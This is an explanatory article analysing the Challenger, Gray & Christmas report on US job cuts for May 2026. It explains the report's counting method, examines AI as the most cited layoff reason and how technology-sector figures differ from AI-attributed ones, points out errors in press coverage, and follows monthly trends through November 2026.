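# The Challenger report on May 2026 job cuts: tech layoffs and AI as the most cited reason

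## What the Challenger report counts and how

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, published its *Challenger Report May 2026* on 4 June 2026. The report counted 97,006 job cuts that US employers announced in May, including 38,242 at technology companies. For the third month in a row, employers attributed more cuts to artificial intelligence (AI) than to any other reason.

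The Challenger report is a private firm's monthly count of job cuts announced by employers. Journalists and financial data services treat it as an economic indicator, and it often comes out just before the government's jobs figures. When an employer's plan to eliminate positions becomes public, the firm adds those positions to the total, whether or not anyone has left yet.

### The firm and its interest in layoffs

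Employers pay outplacement firms to coach the people they let go, help them with résumés and interviews, and sometimes offer them psychological support. According to its website, Challenger, Gray & Christmas became the first such firm in the United States in 1966. Its founder, James E. Challenger, had lost his job at a law firm in 1961 for taking time off, according to the company's obituary, *James E. Challenger, Founder of Outplacement* (2019). By 2019 the company had 27 offices and more than 300 employees, and was helping over 10,000 job seekers a year.

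The firm tracked layoff announcements for its own purposes for years before anyone quoted it. The columnist Al Lewis wrote in Fox Business' *Challenger Thrives in Challenging Economy* that they were its "lifeblood". John Challenger, the founder's son and then chief executive, told Lewis that reporters called in January 1993, when Sears had just announced 50,000 layoffs and IBM was about to announce the first in its history. The reporters wanted a number for their stories and there wasn't one, "so they called us." The firm's published totals now go back to 1989.

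Layoffs bring the firm customers, and its widely quoted monthly report brings it publicity. The web edition of the May 2026 report, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), ends with an invitation to "get started with outplacement solutions". John Challenger bristled when Lewis suggested that bad times for workers were good times for him, and compared the firm to a hospital. Lewis answered that hospitals do profit from patients. The firm also sells to the same kind of employers whose explanations it records, so it has little reason to dispute those explanations in public.

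The firm's interest is more likely to affect its commentary and headlines than its numbers. It publishes falls as readily as rises, and *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) led with the lowest monthly total in 17 months. The headline of the May 2026 report, "AI drives May cuts", presents AI as a cause, while the firm's table lists it only as a reason that employers gave.

### From announcement to table

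The firm does not fully explain its method in its monthly reports. The May 2026 edition has eight tables but no method section or list of the employers counted. Its only notes on procedure are one sentence about early retirement and one about geography. Readers have to infer the rest from scattered remarks and the arithmetic of the tables.

The firm builds its count from individual job-cut plans. *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) reports nearly 450 plans and 153,074 cuts that month, or about 340 cuts per plan. That average is misleading because one large employer can account for most of a sector's cuts. Telecommunications companies announced 15,139 cuts in November 2025, "primarily on plans from Verizon", according to that month's *Challenger Report* (2025), and 176 in December.

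The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Job cuts driven by AI may be underreported* (2025) mentions "public statements and government filings" as the firm's sources for these plans. The main such filing is the notice required by the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. Employers with 100 or more employees must give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, and state labor departments publish the notices. Statistical Ideas (2014), a blog by a former trader, put more weight on the press and described the report as "anecdotal company news" arranged in a statistical table.

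CME Group (2026), the futures exchange operator, gives a narrower definition on its website, where it says the report is based on mass-layoff data from state labor departments. The report must also use other sources. In the *Challenger Report* on November 2026, the firm's Blumenfeld (2026) mentions under Consumer Products a plan by Procter & Gamble to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and a 60-day notice would not reveal a plan of that length. Using both kinds of source could count the same cuts twice, because a company may announce 5,000 cuts in a press release and then file WARN notices, state by state, for the same 5,000 positions. The firm presumably matches the two, but it does not explain how in its reports.

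Challenger records each job-cut plan under the month it was announced and assigns it to one of 30 industries. FinTech, Electronics and Telecommunications are separate from Technology, so the Technology figure is narrower than what many readers would call "tech". Services covers companies that supply other businesses with cleaning, staffing or outsourced work. If a software company drops a staffing contractor, the contractor's cuts would presumably appear under Services. The reports give no rule for companies that fit more than one industry. Amazon, for example, sells goods, runs warehouses and rents out computing power, so it could plausibly go under Retail, Warehousing or Technology.

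The firm assigns cuts to states by "the location of the layoff or corporate headquarters as stated in announcement". Using headquarters can place many cuts in a state where the employees didn't work. For 2025, the firm attributed 303,778 cuts to the District of Columbia, nearly as many as the 308,167 it recorded for all of Government, although federal employees work in every state. The state figures for May 2026 add up to exactly 97,006, the month's total, so the tables place every cut in the United States. When a US company announces a worldwide reduction, the firm must therefore either leave out the foreign positions or assign them to an American state. The firm doesn't specify in its reports which it does.

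### The reasons employers give

Finally, the firm assigns each cut a reason. The cuts listed by reason for May 2026 add up to 97,006, the same as the total, so the firm counts each cut under only one reason.

Employers rarely give just one reason for job cuts. A company may tell staff that it is removing layers of management, saving money and moving investment into AI, and the firm could record those cuts under Restructuring, Cost-Cutting or Artificial Intelligence. Its reports give no rule for choosing among these categories. This is probably the most important gap in the published method for anyone interested in AI, because the rule determines whether mixed cases count toward the AI total. The firm also doesn't test whether the reasons employers give are true. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count reflects those stated reasons and doesn't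 independently measure what drove each cut. An AI-attributed cut is therefore an announced job cut for which the firm has recorded AI as the cited reason.

The report for May 2023 was the first to list AI as a reason for job cuts, with 3,900 cuts. All of them were in the technology sector, according to a CNN story that the firm reproduces on its page for *May 2023 Layoffs Jump on Tech, Retail, Auto* (2023). In early coverage, Shin (2023) overstated the figure in *The A.I. job culling has already begun*, writing that 3,900 people "were laid off due to the technology". The figure counted positions that employers had announced plans to cut.

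The AI heading covers several different situations. Software may already do the work of the people who are leaving, or the employer may only hope that it will. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that companies which blame AI have often written only that they "expect that AI will cover this work". Other employers cut jobs because they lost business to AI products, as the homework site Chegg and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow did, or to make room for hires with AI skills, as Dropbox did (Fortune, 2024). Some cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that whether or not AI takes over a particular job, it is taking "the money for those roles" (quoted in CME Group's 2026 summary of the April figures). Most people who hear that a job was "lost to AI" will think of software doing the work, but the table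 does not separate those cuts from the others.

An older heading, Technological Update, overlaps with AI. In the first half of 2025, employers announced about 20,000 cuts for technological reasons but explicitly attributed only 75 of them to AI. The Ohio Society of CPAs reported that Andy Challenger suspected at the time that some AI cuts were counted under the broader heading because companies "don't want press on it". Tech.co's *7,000 Jobs Lost Last Month Were ‘Specifically’ Due to AI* (2025) quotes the firm as saying that technological updates "likely include artificial intelligence". The heading was "Technological Update (possibly AI)" in the report for December 2025 and "Technological Update (automation)" in the one for May 2026.

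During 2025, the AI total rose from 75 to 54,836, while the Technological Update total stopped growing. The latter was about 20,000 in the middle of the year and 20,219 in both September and December. Employers may have become more willing to name AI, or the firm may have started to classify similar announcements differently. The published figures are consistent with either explanation. Relabelling between the two categories can't explain all of the later increase, though, because their combined total was 75,055 cuts in all of 2025 and 89,067 in the first five months of 2026.

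The other large headings are vague. Closing means the closing of a store, unit or department but doesn't specify why it closed, so cuts at a company that shut a department because software had taken over its work could reasonably be counted there. Restructuring, which the reports do not define, doesn't specify a cause either. Market and Economic Conditions is a cause, though a very broad one. It was the largest private-sector reason in 2025, with 253,206 cuts, compared with 191,480 for Closing and 133,611 for Restructuring.

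The list of reasons also changes with events. It had 28 headings for 2025 and 24 in May 2026, among them Avian Flu, Tariffs and the expiry of a tax credit for electric vehicles. The biggest reason in 2025 was DOGE Actions, named after the Department of Government Efficiency, the body behind that year's federal staff reductions. The firm counted cuts at organisations that had lost federal funding separately, under DOGE Downstream Impact. How high a reason ranks depends partly on how finely the firm divides related reasons.

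### Where the count goes wrong

Some announced job cuts never put anyone out of work. The firm counts workers who take early retirement and has a category for voluntary severance and buyouts. According to the CME Group definition, the report does not separate layoffs due soon from those planned for the long term, or layoffs from attrition, where an employer does not replace workers who leave. Employers can also announce cuts to positions that are already vacant.

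Other plans are later reversed. *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025) lists 5,656 rescinded layoffs and attempts to rehire at eight federal agencies. The firm counted these as hiring plans, so they did not reduce the total of announced cuts. An older handbook entry, O'Reilly's *Corporate Layoff Announcements*, states that the firm does not revise its figures after release. EconoFact's *Were announced layoffs in October 2025 the highest for any October* (2025) cautions that announced cuts may differ from actual layoffs. Cappelli told Fortune that companies used to announce layoffs because their share prices rose on the news, until investors noticed that many of the layoffs were not happening.

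The report also misses some job losses. A restaurant that dismisses six people issues no press release and files no WARN notice, so the report will almost certainly miss those cuts. The count also leaves out jobs that larger employers eliminate in small batches over a longer period. The published figures don't show whether this undercount is larger than the overcount, so the total could be higher or lower than the number of people who lose their jobs.

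Months are also hard to compare because the firm does not adjust its figures for the time of year. Official statisticians routinely remove regular seasonal swings so that a quiet summer does not look like a recovery. Andy Challenger called the slowdown of June 2026 "typical for summer months" in the firm's *Challenger Report* (2026) for that month. He has also said that companies used to announce layoffs near the end of the year, to match their fiscal calendars, until the practice became unpopular after the Great Recession. A seasonal pattern that changes over the decades is harder to remove. Economists who want an adjusted series have to make their own, as Econbrowser's *The Layoff Announcement-Labor Force Ratio and Recessions, 1989-2025* (2026) did with the Census Bureau's adjustment program. Even after adjustment, spikes in announcements did not reliably come before recessions.

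Comparing a month or the year to date with the same period a year earlier avoids the seasonal problem, but one-off events can distort the comparison. The year-to-date total runs from 1 January to the end of the month in question. Any such total for 2026 looks low beside 2025's because the 2025 figures included the federal cuts.

### The official measures

Initial jobless claims are first applications for state unemployment benefits, which the US Labor Department adds up every week. Continuing claims count people still receiving benefits after their first week. Workers file claims after losing a job, whereas the Challenger report counts cuts that employers plan, which may be months or years from taking effect. The CME Group page is therefore mistaken in calling the report "basically a rehash" of the weekly claims.

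Nonfarm payrolls are the official monthly estimate of the number of US jobs outside farming, based on a survey of employers. The monthly change is a net figure, so 50,000 dismissals at some companies and 50,000 hires at others cancel out. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, or JOLTS, estimates openings, hires, and layoffs and discharges separately. It is the closest official counterpart to a count of layoffs that have happened, which is what many readers take the Challenger report to be. JOLTS, the claims figures and the payroll figures do not record whether an employer blamed AI.

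WARN notices are official documents, but they also describe plans. Employers later rescind or modify some of them, according to *What we do*, the guide to an unofficial database of the filings. The law requires 60 days' notice, but the filings have not given early warning in recessions. In the three since 1990, they typically lagged behind initial unemployment claims, according to *WARN Act Layoffs vs Initial Unemployment Claims*, a page from another unofficial tracker.

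## What the report said about May 2026

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) recorded 97,006 announced job cuts, 16% more than April's 83,387 and 3% more than the 93,816 of May 2025. Announced cuts had risen for three months in a row, from 48,307 in February. They fell 53% in June, to 45,849, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). The firm has not revised the May total, which Blumenfeld still gave as 97,006 in the report for November. No month between May and November had come close to that total. Through November, May was one of only three months in 2026 with more announced cuts than the same month of 2025.

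From January to May, however, employers announced 397,755 cuts, 43% fewer than the 696,309 announced in the same months of 2025. Nine-tenths of that drop came from the government sector, where announced cuts fell from 284,827 to 15,918.

The firm called the federal cuts a "distortion" and wrote that, "stripping out that distortion", 2026 was running roughly even with 2024, when employers had announced 385,859 cuts by the end of May. CFO Dive (2026) repeated the sentence. But the firm had compared 2026 with a different year instead of removing the federal cuts from the 2025 total. Without the Government sector, cuts fell 7%, from 411,482 in 2025 to 381,837 in 2026. Bloomberg's Fanzeres (2026), in *US tech sector announces most job cuts in nearly two years*, gave the same 7% for the private sector. So the first five months of 2026 were slightly worse than 2024 and, excluding federal cuts, slightly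 better than 2025.

### Sectors

Six of the firm's 30 sectors accounted for 69% of the May total.

| Sector | May 2026 | Year to date 2026 | Year to date 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 38,242 | 123,653 | 74,716 | +66% |
| Transportation | 6,909 | 40,388 | 7,356 | +449% |
| Services | 6,268 | 17,065 | 44,273 | −61% |
| FinTech | 5,731 | 6,403 | 1,143 | +460% |
| Pharmaceutical | 5,045 | 12,485 | 1,463 | +753% |
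| Government | 4,499 | 15,918 | 284,827 | −94% |
| All 30 sectors | 97,006 | 397,755 | 696,309 | −43% |

Technology made up 39% of the month's cuts, more than five times Transportation's share. Adding the separate FinTech, Electronics and Telecommunications sectors brings the total to 44,449 cuts, or 46%.

US job cuts were 3% higher than in May 2025 and reached their highest May level since 2020, but they fell outside Technology. Technology companies announced 27,644 more cuts than a year earlier, while all other sectors together announced 24,454 fewer, a fall of 29%. Services and Retail accounted for the decline, with cuts falling from 22,492 to 6,268 in Services and from 11,483 to 1,616 in Retail. In the year to date, cuts were up 66% in Technology and down 23% across all other sectors excluding Government.

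Technology accounted for much less of the increase from April. Its job cuts rose by 4,881 from April's 33,361, while total cuts rose by 13,619. Transportation and FinTech each contributed more to the increase.

Outside Technology, the sector figures vary widely from month to month. FinTech companies announced 672 cuts from January through April, none of them in April, and then 5,731 in May. Insurance went from 25 cuts in April to 3,219 in May. A handful of large plans presumably caused these jumps, though the firm doesn't name the companies. The very large percentage increases in the table are also calculated from small numbers. Pharmaceutical companies had announced only 1,463 cuts by May 2025, so a few big plans were enough to produce a 753% rise.

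Andy Challenger said in the April report that pharmaceutical layoffs typically come after patents expire, but that new technology, competition and regulation were also disrupting the industry, Blumenfeld reported. In June, Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited "elevated costs and shifting trade conditions" for the cuts in transportation. About 33,500 of that sector's 40,388 cuts came before May.

California led with 35,101 cuts in May, followed by Tennessee with 12,993, Florida with 6,888 and Massachusetts with 6,288. Tennessee employers had announced only about 3,300 cuts in the previous four months. The report does not explain the jump, though some of the positions may be counted there only because the company has its headquarters in the state.

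### Reasons

AI was the cited reason for 38,579 of the May cuts, the most in any month since the firm began tracking it in 2023.

| Cited reason | May 2026 | Share of May | Year to date 2026 | Share of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | 38,579 | 40% | 87,714 | 22% |
| Market/Economic Conditions | 16,587 | 17% | 69,645 | 18% |
| Closing | 14,546 | 15% | 66,733 | 17% |
| Restructuring | 9,942 | 10% | 52,249 | 13% |
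| Bankruptcy | 5,637 | 6% | 8,888 | 2% |
| All reasons | 97,006 | 100% | 397,755 | 100% |

In April, employers had attributed 26% of all cuts to AI. AI-attributed cuts rose by 17,089 in May, while cuts for all other reasons fell by 3,470, so AI-attributed cuts account for the whole increase in the total. This is the best support for the firm's headline, "AI drives May cuts to 97,006", although some of the rise could come from employers newly attributing to AI cuts they would have made anyway.

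In May, AI also became the most cited reason for job cuts in the year to date. At the end of April it had been third with 49,135 cuts, behind Market and Economic Conditions with 53,058 and Closing with 52,187. Tom's Hardware's *US tech layoffs record single-highest month in two years* (2026) reported the May figures but still ranked AI third for the year, behind market conditions and restructuring. Third was AI's rank in April, but Restructuring had been fourth that month.

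Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026) called bankruptcy the second-leading reason in May, but it was fifth. The mistake is easy to make because bankruptcy comes right after AI in Challenger's text, and the May figure for Market and Economic Conditions appears only in the table.

The report lists only 205 of the 97,006 cuts under No Reason Provided. Companies tend to be vague about layoffs, so Challenger must often be choosing a category based on imprecise wording.

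Andy Challenger said that sharp rises in two of the smaller reasons for cuts, mergers and bankruptcies, showed companies "restructuring aggressively as they reposition for an AI-driven economy". May's bankruptcy cuts were the highest for any month since February 2025, when the firm recorded 35,172. Acquisitions and mergers accounted for 11,989 cuts in the year to date, up from 1,889 a year earlier, although May's 2,622 was close to the monthly average for January through April.

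The link to AI is much weaker. A bankrupt company usually cuts jobs because it can't pay its bills, and Challenger listed these cuts under Bankruptcy rather than AI. Some of the mergers may have been related to AI, but the report gives no examples.

He was more cautious in his general remarks, saying that "AI isn't yet the jobpocalypse some predicted". He compared AI to spreadsheets and email, and expected it to make workers more productive eventually. But he said companies were "already acting on it", and that the open question was how fast AI would change the workforce.

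The first of these claims fits the firm's own totals, which show no general surge in announced cuts. The prediction about productivity rests only on the analogy, because the report does not measure productivity. The count shows only that companies mention AI when they announce cuts, not whether they are acting on it.

The firm also does not always distinguish announced cuts from lost jobs. Its report describes the AI-attributed cuts as 22% "of all 2026 layoffs" and says the Services sector cut 6,268 jobs in May, though the table counts announcements. Journalists went further, with Fox Business writing in its headline that employers "axed 97,000 workers in May".

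### Technology cuts and AI-attributed cuts

The Technology total (38,242) and the AI total (38,579) differ by only 337, but they measure different things. The first counts cuts at technology companies for any reason, and the second counts cuts for which Challenger recorded AI as the reason, at any kind of company.

Several outlets confused the Technology figure with the AI figure. Entrepreneur's *US Tech Layoffs Hit a Two-Year High in May* (2026) called AI the leading reason for job cuts, "with 38,242 positions eliminated in May", but that number is the Technology figure, and it counts planned cuts, not completed layoffs. PYMNTS's *Tech Layoffs Hit 2-Year High as Companies Embrace AI* (2026) gave the Technology figure and then described AI as the main reason for "these layoffs", but Challenger's ranking of reasons covers all sectors. AI may well have been the main reason within Technology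 too, but Challenger publishes no table of reasons by sector, so outsiders can't check.

The report shows that the cuts attributed to AI and the cuts by technology companies are different groups. It says "the bulk" of the 5,731 cuts in FinTech, which it counts separately from Technology, cited AI. If "the bulk" means more than half, at least 2,866 of the 38,579 AI-attributed cuts were in FinTech, which leaves at most 35,713 in Technology. Technology companies announced 38,242 cuts, so at least 2,529 of those cuts, or about 7%, were not attributed to AI.

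If every FinTech cut cited AI, the minimum rises to 5,394, or 14%. In general, the number of Technology cuts with other reasons equals the number of AI-attributed cuts outside Technology minus 337.

The real number is probably higher than either minimum, because FinTech is unlikely to have been the only other sector where employers cited AI. In the April report, for instance, Andy Challenger named AI as the main reason for the year's cuts at chemical companies. Each May cut attributed to AI in those other sectors means one more Technology cut for which employers did not cite AI.

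The tables don't set a useful lower limit on the share of Technology cuts that cited AI, since they would still add up if that share were small. The main evidence for a larger share is Andy Challenger's statement that Technology is "the primary industry citing it", which suggests a large overlap but doesn't give its size.

The industry totals also depend on how the firm classifies companies. Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, announced around 3,000 cuts in May, according to PYMNTS. The firm could reasonably count Intuit under Technology or FinTech, and 3,000 cuts would be more than half of the FinTech total.

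From April to May, Technology cuts rose by 4,881 and AI-attributed cuts rose by 17,089. Even if all the additional Technology cuts were attributed to AI, they would leave about 12,200 of the additional AI-attributed cuts unexplained. FinTech can account for up to 5,731 of these. The rest came from other sectors or from a larger share of technology companies citing AI.

### Which records the May figures set

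The Technology total was the sector's highest for a single month since August 2024, when Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Announced by US-Based Companies Surge in August 2024* (2024) recorded 39,563 cuts. The May 2026 report gives this comparison correctly in its text.

The report's headline, "YTD tech cuts highest since 2023", refers to the year to date and is also correct. Technology companies had announced 123,653 cuts by the end of May 2026, compared with 136,831 by the end of May 2023, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In 2024, they had announced only 105,426 by the end of August.

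When the firm put the report on its website, Blumenfeld dropped the "YTD" from the headline and wrote "tech cuts highest since 2023". Most people will read that as a claim about May because it appears below a heading about that month, and for May it is false.

Andy Challenger made the same false claim outright. In both editions he says that Technology "saw its steepest month of cuts since early 2023", just after a paragraph that gives the higher figure for August 2024. He may have been thinking of January 2023, when the sector announced 41,829 cuts, because the firm had used that month for comparison in its August 2024 report. In a later copy of the web page by Blumenfeld, the quotation is the vaguer "steepest cuts since early 2023", and the headline above it still lacks the "YTD". PYMNTS had printed the original quotation by then.

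Most of the press avoided this error. Fanzeres wrote that tech layoffs were the highest in "nearly two years" and gave August 2024 as the earlier peak. NDTV's *US Tech Sector Announces Its Highest Layoffs In Almost Two Years* (2026) did the same. Headline writers at Entrepreneur, PYMNTS and Tom's Hardware rounded this up to two years, although the articles had "nearly" or "almost". August 2024 was 21 months before May 2026, so those headlines are slightly wrong.

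The technology sector announced nearly as many cuts in May 2026 as in August 2024, but employers gave very different reasons for them. In August 2024 they cited AI for 5,943 cuts, all in Technology, which was 15% of the sector's total. Across all industries that month, the most cited reason was Cost-Cutting, with 37,403 cuts.

The total for all sectors was the highest for any May since 2020, when employers announced 397,016 cuts early in the pandemic. It was only 3,190 higher than in May 2025, and a record for May is not necessarily high compared with other months.

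Employers announced more job cuts in January 2026 than in May, with 108,435 in Challenger's monthly table. The totals for February, March, April and October of 2025 were also higher than the May 2026 total.

Some outlets omitted the words "for the month". PYMNTS called May "the highest month for layoffs since May 2020". The summary at the top of New Kerala's *AI Overtakes All Other Causes of US Job Cuts in 2026* (2026) describes the month's layoffs as "the highest since the pandemic began", although the article itself correctly limits the comparison to May totals. The omission matters because employers announced 275,240 cuts in March 2025, nearly three times as many as in May 2026.

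### Hiring plans

The firm also counted 19,536 planned hires announced in May, nearly twice April's 10,049 and about twice the 9,683 of May 2025. CME Group wrongly gave the increase from May 2025 as 361.2%, which is the increase from the 4,236 planned hires of May 2024.

Technology companies accounted for 11,250 of the month's planned hires, or 58%. Electronics followed with 3,158 and insurance with 1,435. Energy companies, which were benefiting from high oil prices, announced 800, their most since October 2025.

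Employers announced 80,472 planned hires in the first five months of 2026, barely more than the 79,741 in the same months of 2025. NDTV mistakenly gave 80,472 as the number for May alone, about four times the actual May figure. Fanzeres correctly reported it as the year-to-date total, and added that it was higher than in 2024 and 2025 but well below every year from 2019 to 2023. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, employers had announced 452,652 planned hires by the end of May.

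These January-to-May totals leave out September and October, which accounted for 79% of the hiring plans announced in 2025, presumably because retailers and delivery companies announce their holiday hiring then.

The firm contradicts itself about which sector planned the most hiring this year. The report's text lists Automotive first for the year to date, with 12,258 planned hires, followed by Entertainment/Leisure with 8,796, Aerospace/Defense with 7,676 and Government with 7,368. Technology isn't on the list, though its 11,250 planned hires in May alone would put it second. In the same report, Andy Challenger calls Technology "the sector with the most hiring plans this year".

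The firm's table shows that he was right. Technology had 13,480 planned hires by the end of May and was first, with Automotive second.

The error probably came from reusing the text of the April report, in which Blumenfeld listed the same four sectors in the same order. That order was correct at the time, because Technology had only 2,230 planned hires. For May, someone at the firm seems to have updated the numbers for those four sectors without checking whether another sector had overtaken them. The comparison figure for Automotive wasn't updated either. The text gives 4,874 planned hires "through May 2025", which is the April report's figure for the period through April, while the May table gives 5,736. In June, Challenger, Gray & Christmas again had Technology in first place, with 14,761 planned hires to Automotive's 12,636.

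Technology's lead in hiring plans comes almost entirely from May. The sector's plans for the year were 51% below those of 2025 at the end of April and 145% above them at the end of May. One or two big announcements could produce that swing, but Challenger doesn't name the companies behind it. In June the sector added only 1,281 planned hires.

Entrepreneur concluded from the hiring figures that the companies cutting the most jobs were also hiring the most, and that "they just want different people". This may be true of some companies, but it can't be established from the report, because the firm's tables give hiring plans by sector, without company names or occupations. The 11,250 planned hires may have come from companies that weren't cutting jobs.

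Technology companies announced 3.4 job cuts for every planned hire in May, and about nine in the year to date. Those ratios don't measure how fast the sector was shrinking, because Challenger misses far more of the hiring than of the cuts. Companies fill most vacancies without announcing a hiring plan, whereas a large layoff usually becomes public.

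## AI-attributed cuts from 2023 to November 2026

AI-attributed cuts reached a record 38,579 in May 2026. In the six monthly reports since, the count has fallen as low as 1,265 and risen back to 20,992, a little over half the May figure.

### Before 2026

Challenger counted 4,247 AI-attributed cuts in 2023, 12,742 in 2024 and 54,836 in 2025. The total roughly tripled in 2024 and quadrupled in 2025, but the growth was uneven. May 2023, the first month of tracking, accounted for 3,900 of that year's cuts, and August 2024 accounted for nearly half of 2024's.

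In 2025, employers cited AI for 75 cuts in the first half of the year and about 10,300 in July and August together. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* lists 7,000 for September. Fortune (2025) reported 31,039 in October but cautioned that Challenger's data are "known to be volatile". Blumenfeld reported 6,280 in November, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 142 in December.

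AI-attributed job cuts in May 2026 exceeded the October 2025 count, which in January could reasonably have been seen as the peak.

### The rise to May and the months after

| Month, 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI share | Technology cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% | 22,291 |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,700 | 10% | 11,039 |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% | 18,720 |
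| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% | 33,361 |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% | 38,242 |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% | 15,503 |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% | 9,867 |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% | 6,103 |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% | 10,799 |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% | 5,576 |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% | 6,949 |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% | 178,450 |

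The AI figure for September and the Technology figures for January and October are differences between the firm's published totals. The AI figures for January and February are estimates based on the published shares, and the two months totaled 12,304.

Trading Economics' *US Job Cuts at 3-Month High* reported that March was the first month of 2026 in which AI was the most cited reason for job cuts. From February to May, the monthly total doubled, rising by 48,699, and AI-attributed cuts made up about 70% of the increase. AI accounted for only 6,149 of the 22,767 increase from March to April, but AI-attributed cuts rose by more than the total did from April to May.

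CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* gave April's total job cuts as 88,387, which is 5,000 too high. The 26% share it gave for AI is correct, but only when calculated from Challenger's total of 83,387.

By the end of May, AI-attributed cuts for the year had passed the total for 2024 and 2025 combined (Eastern Mirror, 2026). They had also passed the 71,825 that Challenger had previously recorded since it began tracking them.

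In June, total job cuts fell by more than half, which CME Group (2026) found unsurprising for the summer. AI-attributed cuts fell by 24,550 and cuts for other reasons fell by 26,607. AI remained the most cited reason.

July had the fewest announced cuts of any month since July 2024, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), and AI was the most cited reason for the fifth month in a row. AI-attributed cuts fell by 22%, but their share of all cuts rose from 31% to 33% because cuts for other reasons fell by 29%.

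The run ended in August. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) ranked Restructuring first, with 16,173 cuts, or 31%, and AI fourth, behind Market and Economic Conditions and Closing. Restructuring may have led because of very few companies. Telecommunications firms announced 4,113 cuts that month, nearly all from one restructuring plan, and Consumer Products companies announced 10,057, mostly from Procter & Gamble and Estée Lauder.

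Market and Economic Conditions was the most cited reason for job cuts in September, according to 李's *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷*, a Chinese-language article on the business site Wallstreetcn. That reason stayed first in October and November. Total announced cuts were the lowest for September in four years, according to CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026), and the lowest for October since 2023, according to Bramwell's *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years* (2026).

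### Why the AI count fell in August

Part of the explanation is that technology companies' announced cuts fell from 38,242 in May to 6,103 in August. This can't be the whole explanation, because their cuts rose 77% in September, to 10,799, while AI-attributed cuts across all sectors barely moved.

From August to October, technology companies announced 22,478 cuts, while employers across all sectors attributed 8,688 to AI. Even if all 8,688 were at technology companies, AI would be the recorded reason for only 39% of the sector's cuts, and most would have another recorded reason. The same calculation can't rule out AI as the reason for all of the sector's cuts in May, because AI-attributed cuts across all employers outnumbered technology cuts that month.

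Employers may have had other reasons, or they may have changed their wording. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' July report, Andy Challenger predicted that companies would become "even more careful in their announcements" as regulations took shape, making AI's effect on jobs harder to track. The AI count fell by two-thirds the following month, which may support his prediction. But three months later it was back above 20,000, so employers don't seem to have become lastingly more cautious.

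The July report also explained how Challenger treats unclear cases, which its reports seldom do. Visa announced a 7% reduction as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger recorded it under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, was harder to classify. It eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, and hospital leaders called that misleading.

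Challenger put the 12 positions under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", the heading it uses when a company gives new technology as the main reason and only alludes to AI. Those 12 were the only cuts it added to either of its technological headings from June to August, so the AI cuts that disappeared in August were not counted there. Some could have been counted under Restructuring, which rose from 2,815 cuts in July to 16,173 in August.

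### Procter & Gamble, Allstate and the November rebound

In November, employers announced 75,321 cuts, 71% more than in October and the most for any November since 2022. AI-attributed cuts rose by 19,727, which was 63% of the total increase. Market and Economic Conditions was still the most cited reason, with 25,107 cuts, or 33% of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

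Andy Challenger said of AI, "What is different is who is citing it," and pointed to consumer product makers and insurers. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts in total, so at least 14,043 of the 20,992 AI-attributed cuts, or two-thirds, came from other sectors. In July, he had said that AI-related cutting was "limited outside of the Tech sector". By then, the firm had recorded AI as the reason for only one set of cuts in health care, 39 positions at a California telehealth provider.

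Blumenfeld reported that Consumer Products led all sectors in November with 16,807 cuts, its highest monthly total since at least 2012. Procter & Gamble cited AI as one reason for shrinking its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, the most on record for the sector and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts.

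Blumenfeld gives Procter & Gamble's plan as a percentage, so the number of positions Challenger recorded for it is uncertain. Puri (2026), in *More Than 7,600 Workers Hit by Pre-Thanksgiving Layoff Announcements*, put the company's planned reductions at about 7,000. Challenger may have recorded more, judging by its November totals. Consumer Products cuts that month were some 14,000 above their January-to-July average of about 2,600 a month. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790 cuts, also some 14,000 above its average of about 1,200 a month from January to July. If the plan alone caused both increases, Challenger recorded it at roughly 14,000 positions, but this is a rough guess because other employers could have contributed to either increase.

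Whatever the number, most of those positions will exist for some time yet. According to a note in Challenger's summer reports, the firm "records the announced figure" when a company announces a reduction as a range or over several years. A plan announced in November 2026 that runs to 2030 therefore counts in full that month. The Hill's article on the report, reprinted in Inland News Today as *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), said employers had "shed 75,321 jobs over last month". That is wrong for at least Procter & Gamble, whose cuts could come up to four years later.

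Procter & Gamble also appears in the August report, as one of the two companies behind that month's 10,057 Consumer Products cuts. Challenger attributed only 3,462 cuts to AI across all sectors in August, so it must have listed at least 6,595 of the Consumer Products cuts under another reason. It is quite possible that Challenger put Procter & Gamble's cuts mostly under Restructuring in August and under AI in November. Challenger doesn't specify how much the two plans overlap, if at all.

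### How one announcement moves the monthly share

When companies attribute few cuts to AI, one large plan attributed to it can sharply raise AI's share of all cuts. In October, AI accounted for 1,265 of 43,994 cuts, or 3%. If one more company had announced 10,000 cuts and cited AI, the share would have been 21% (11,265 of 53,994).

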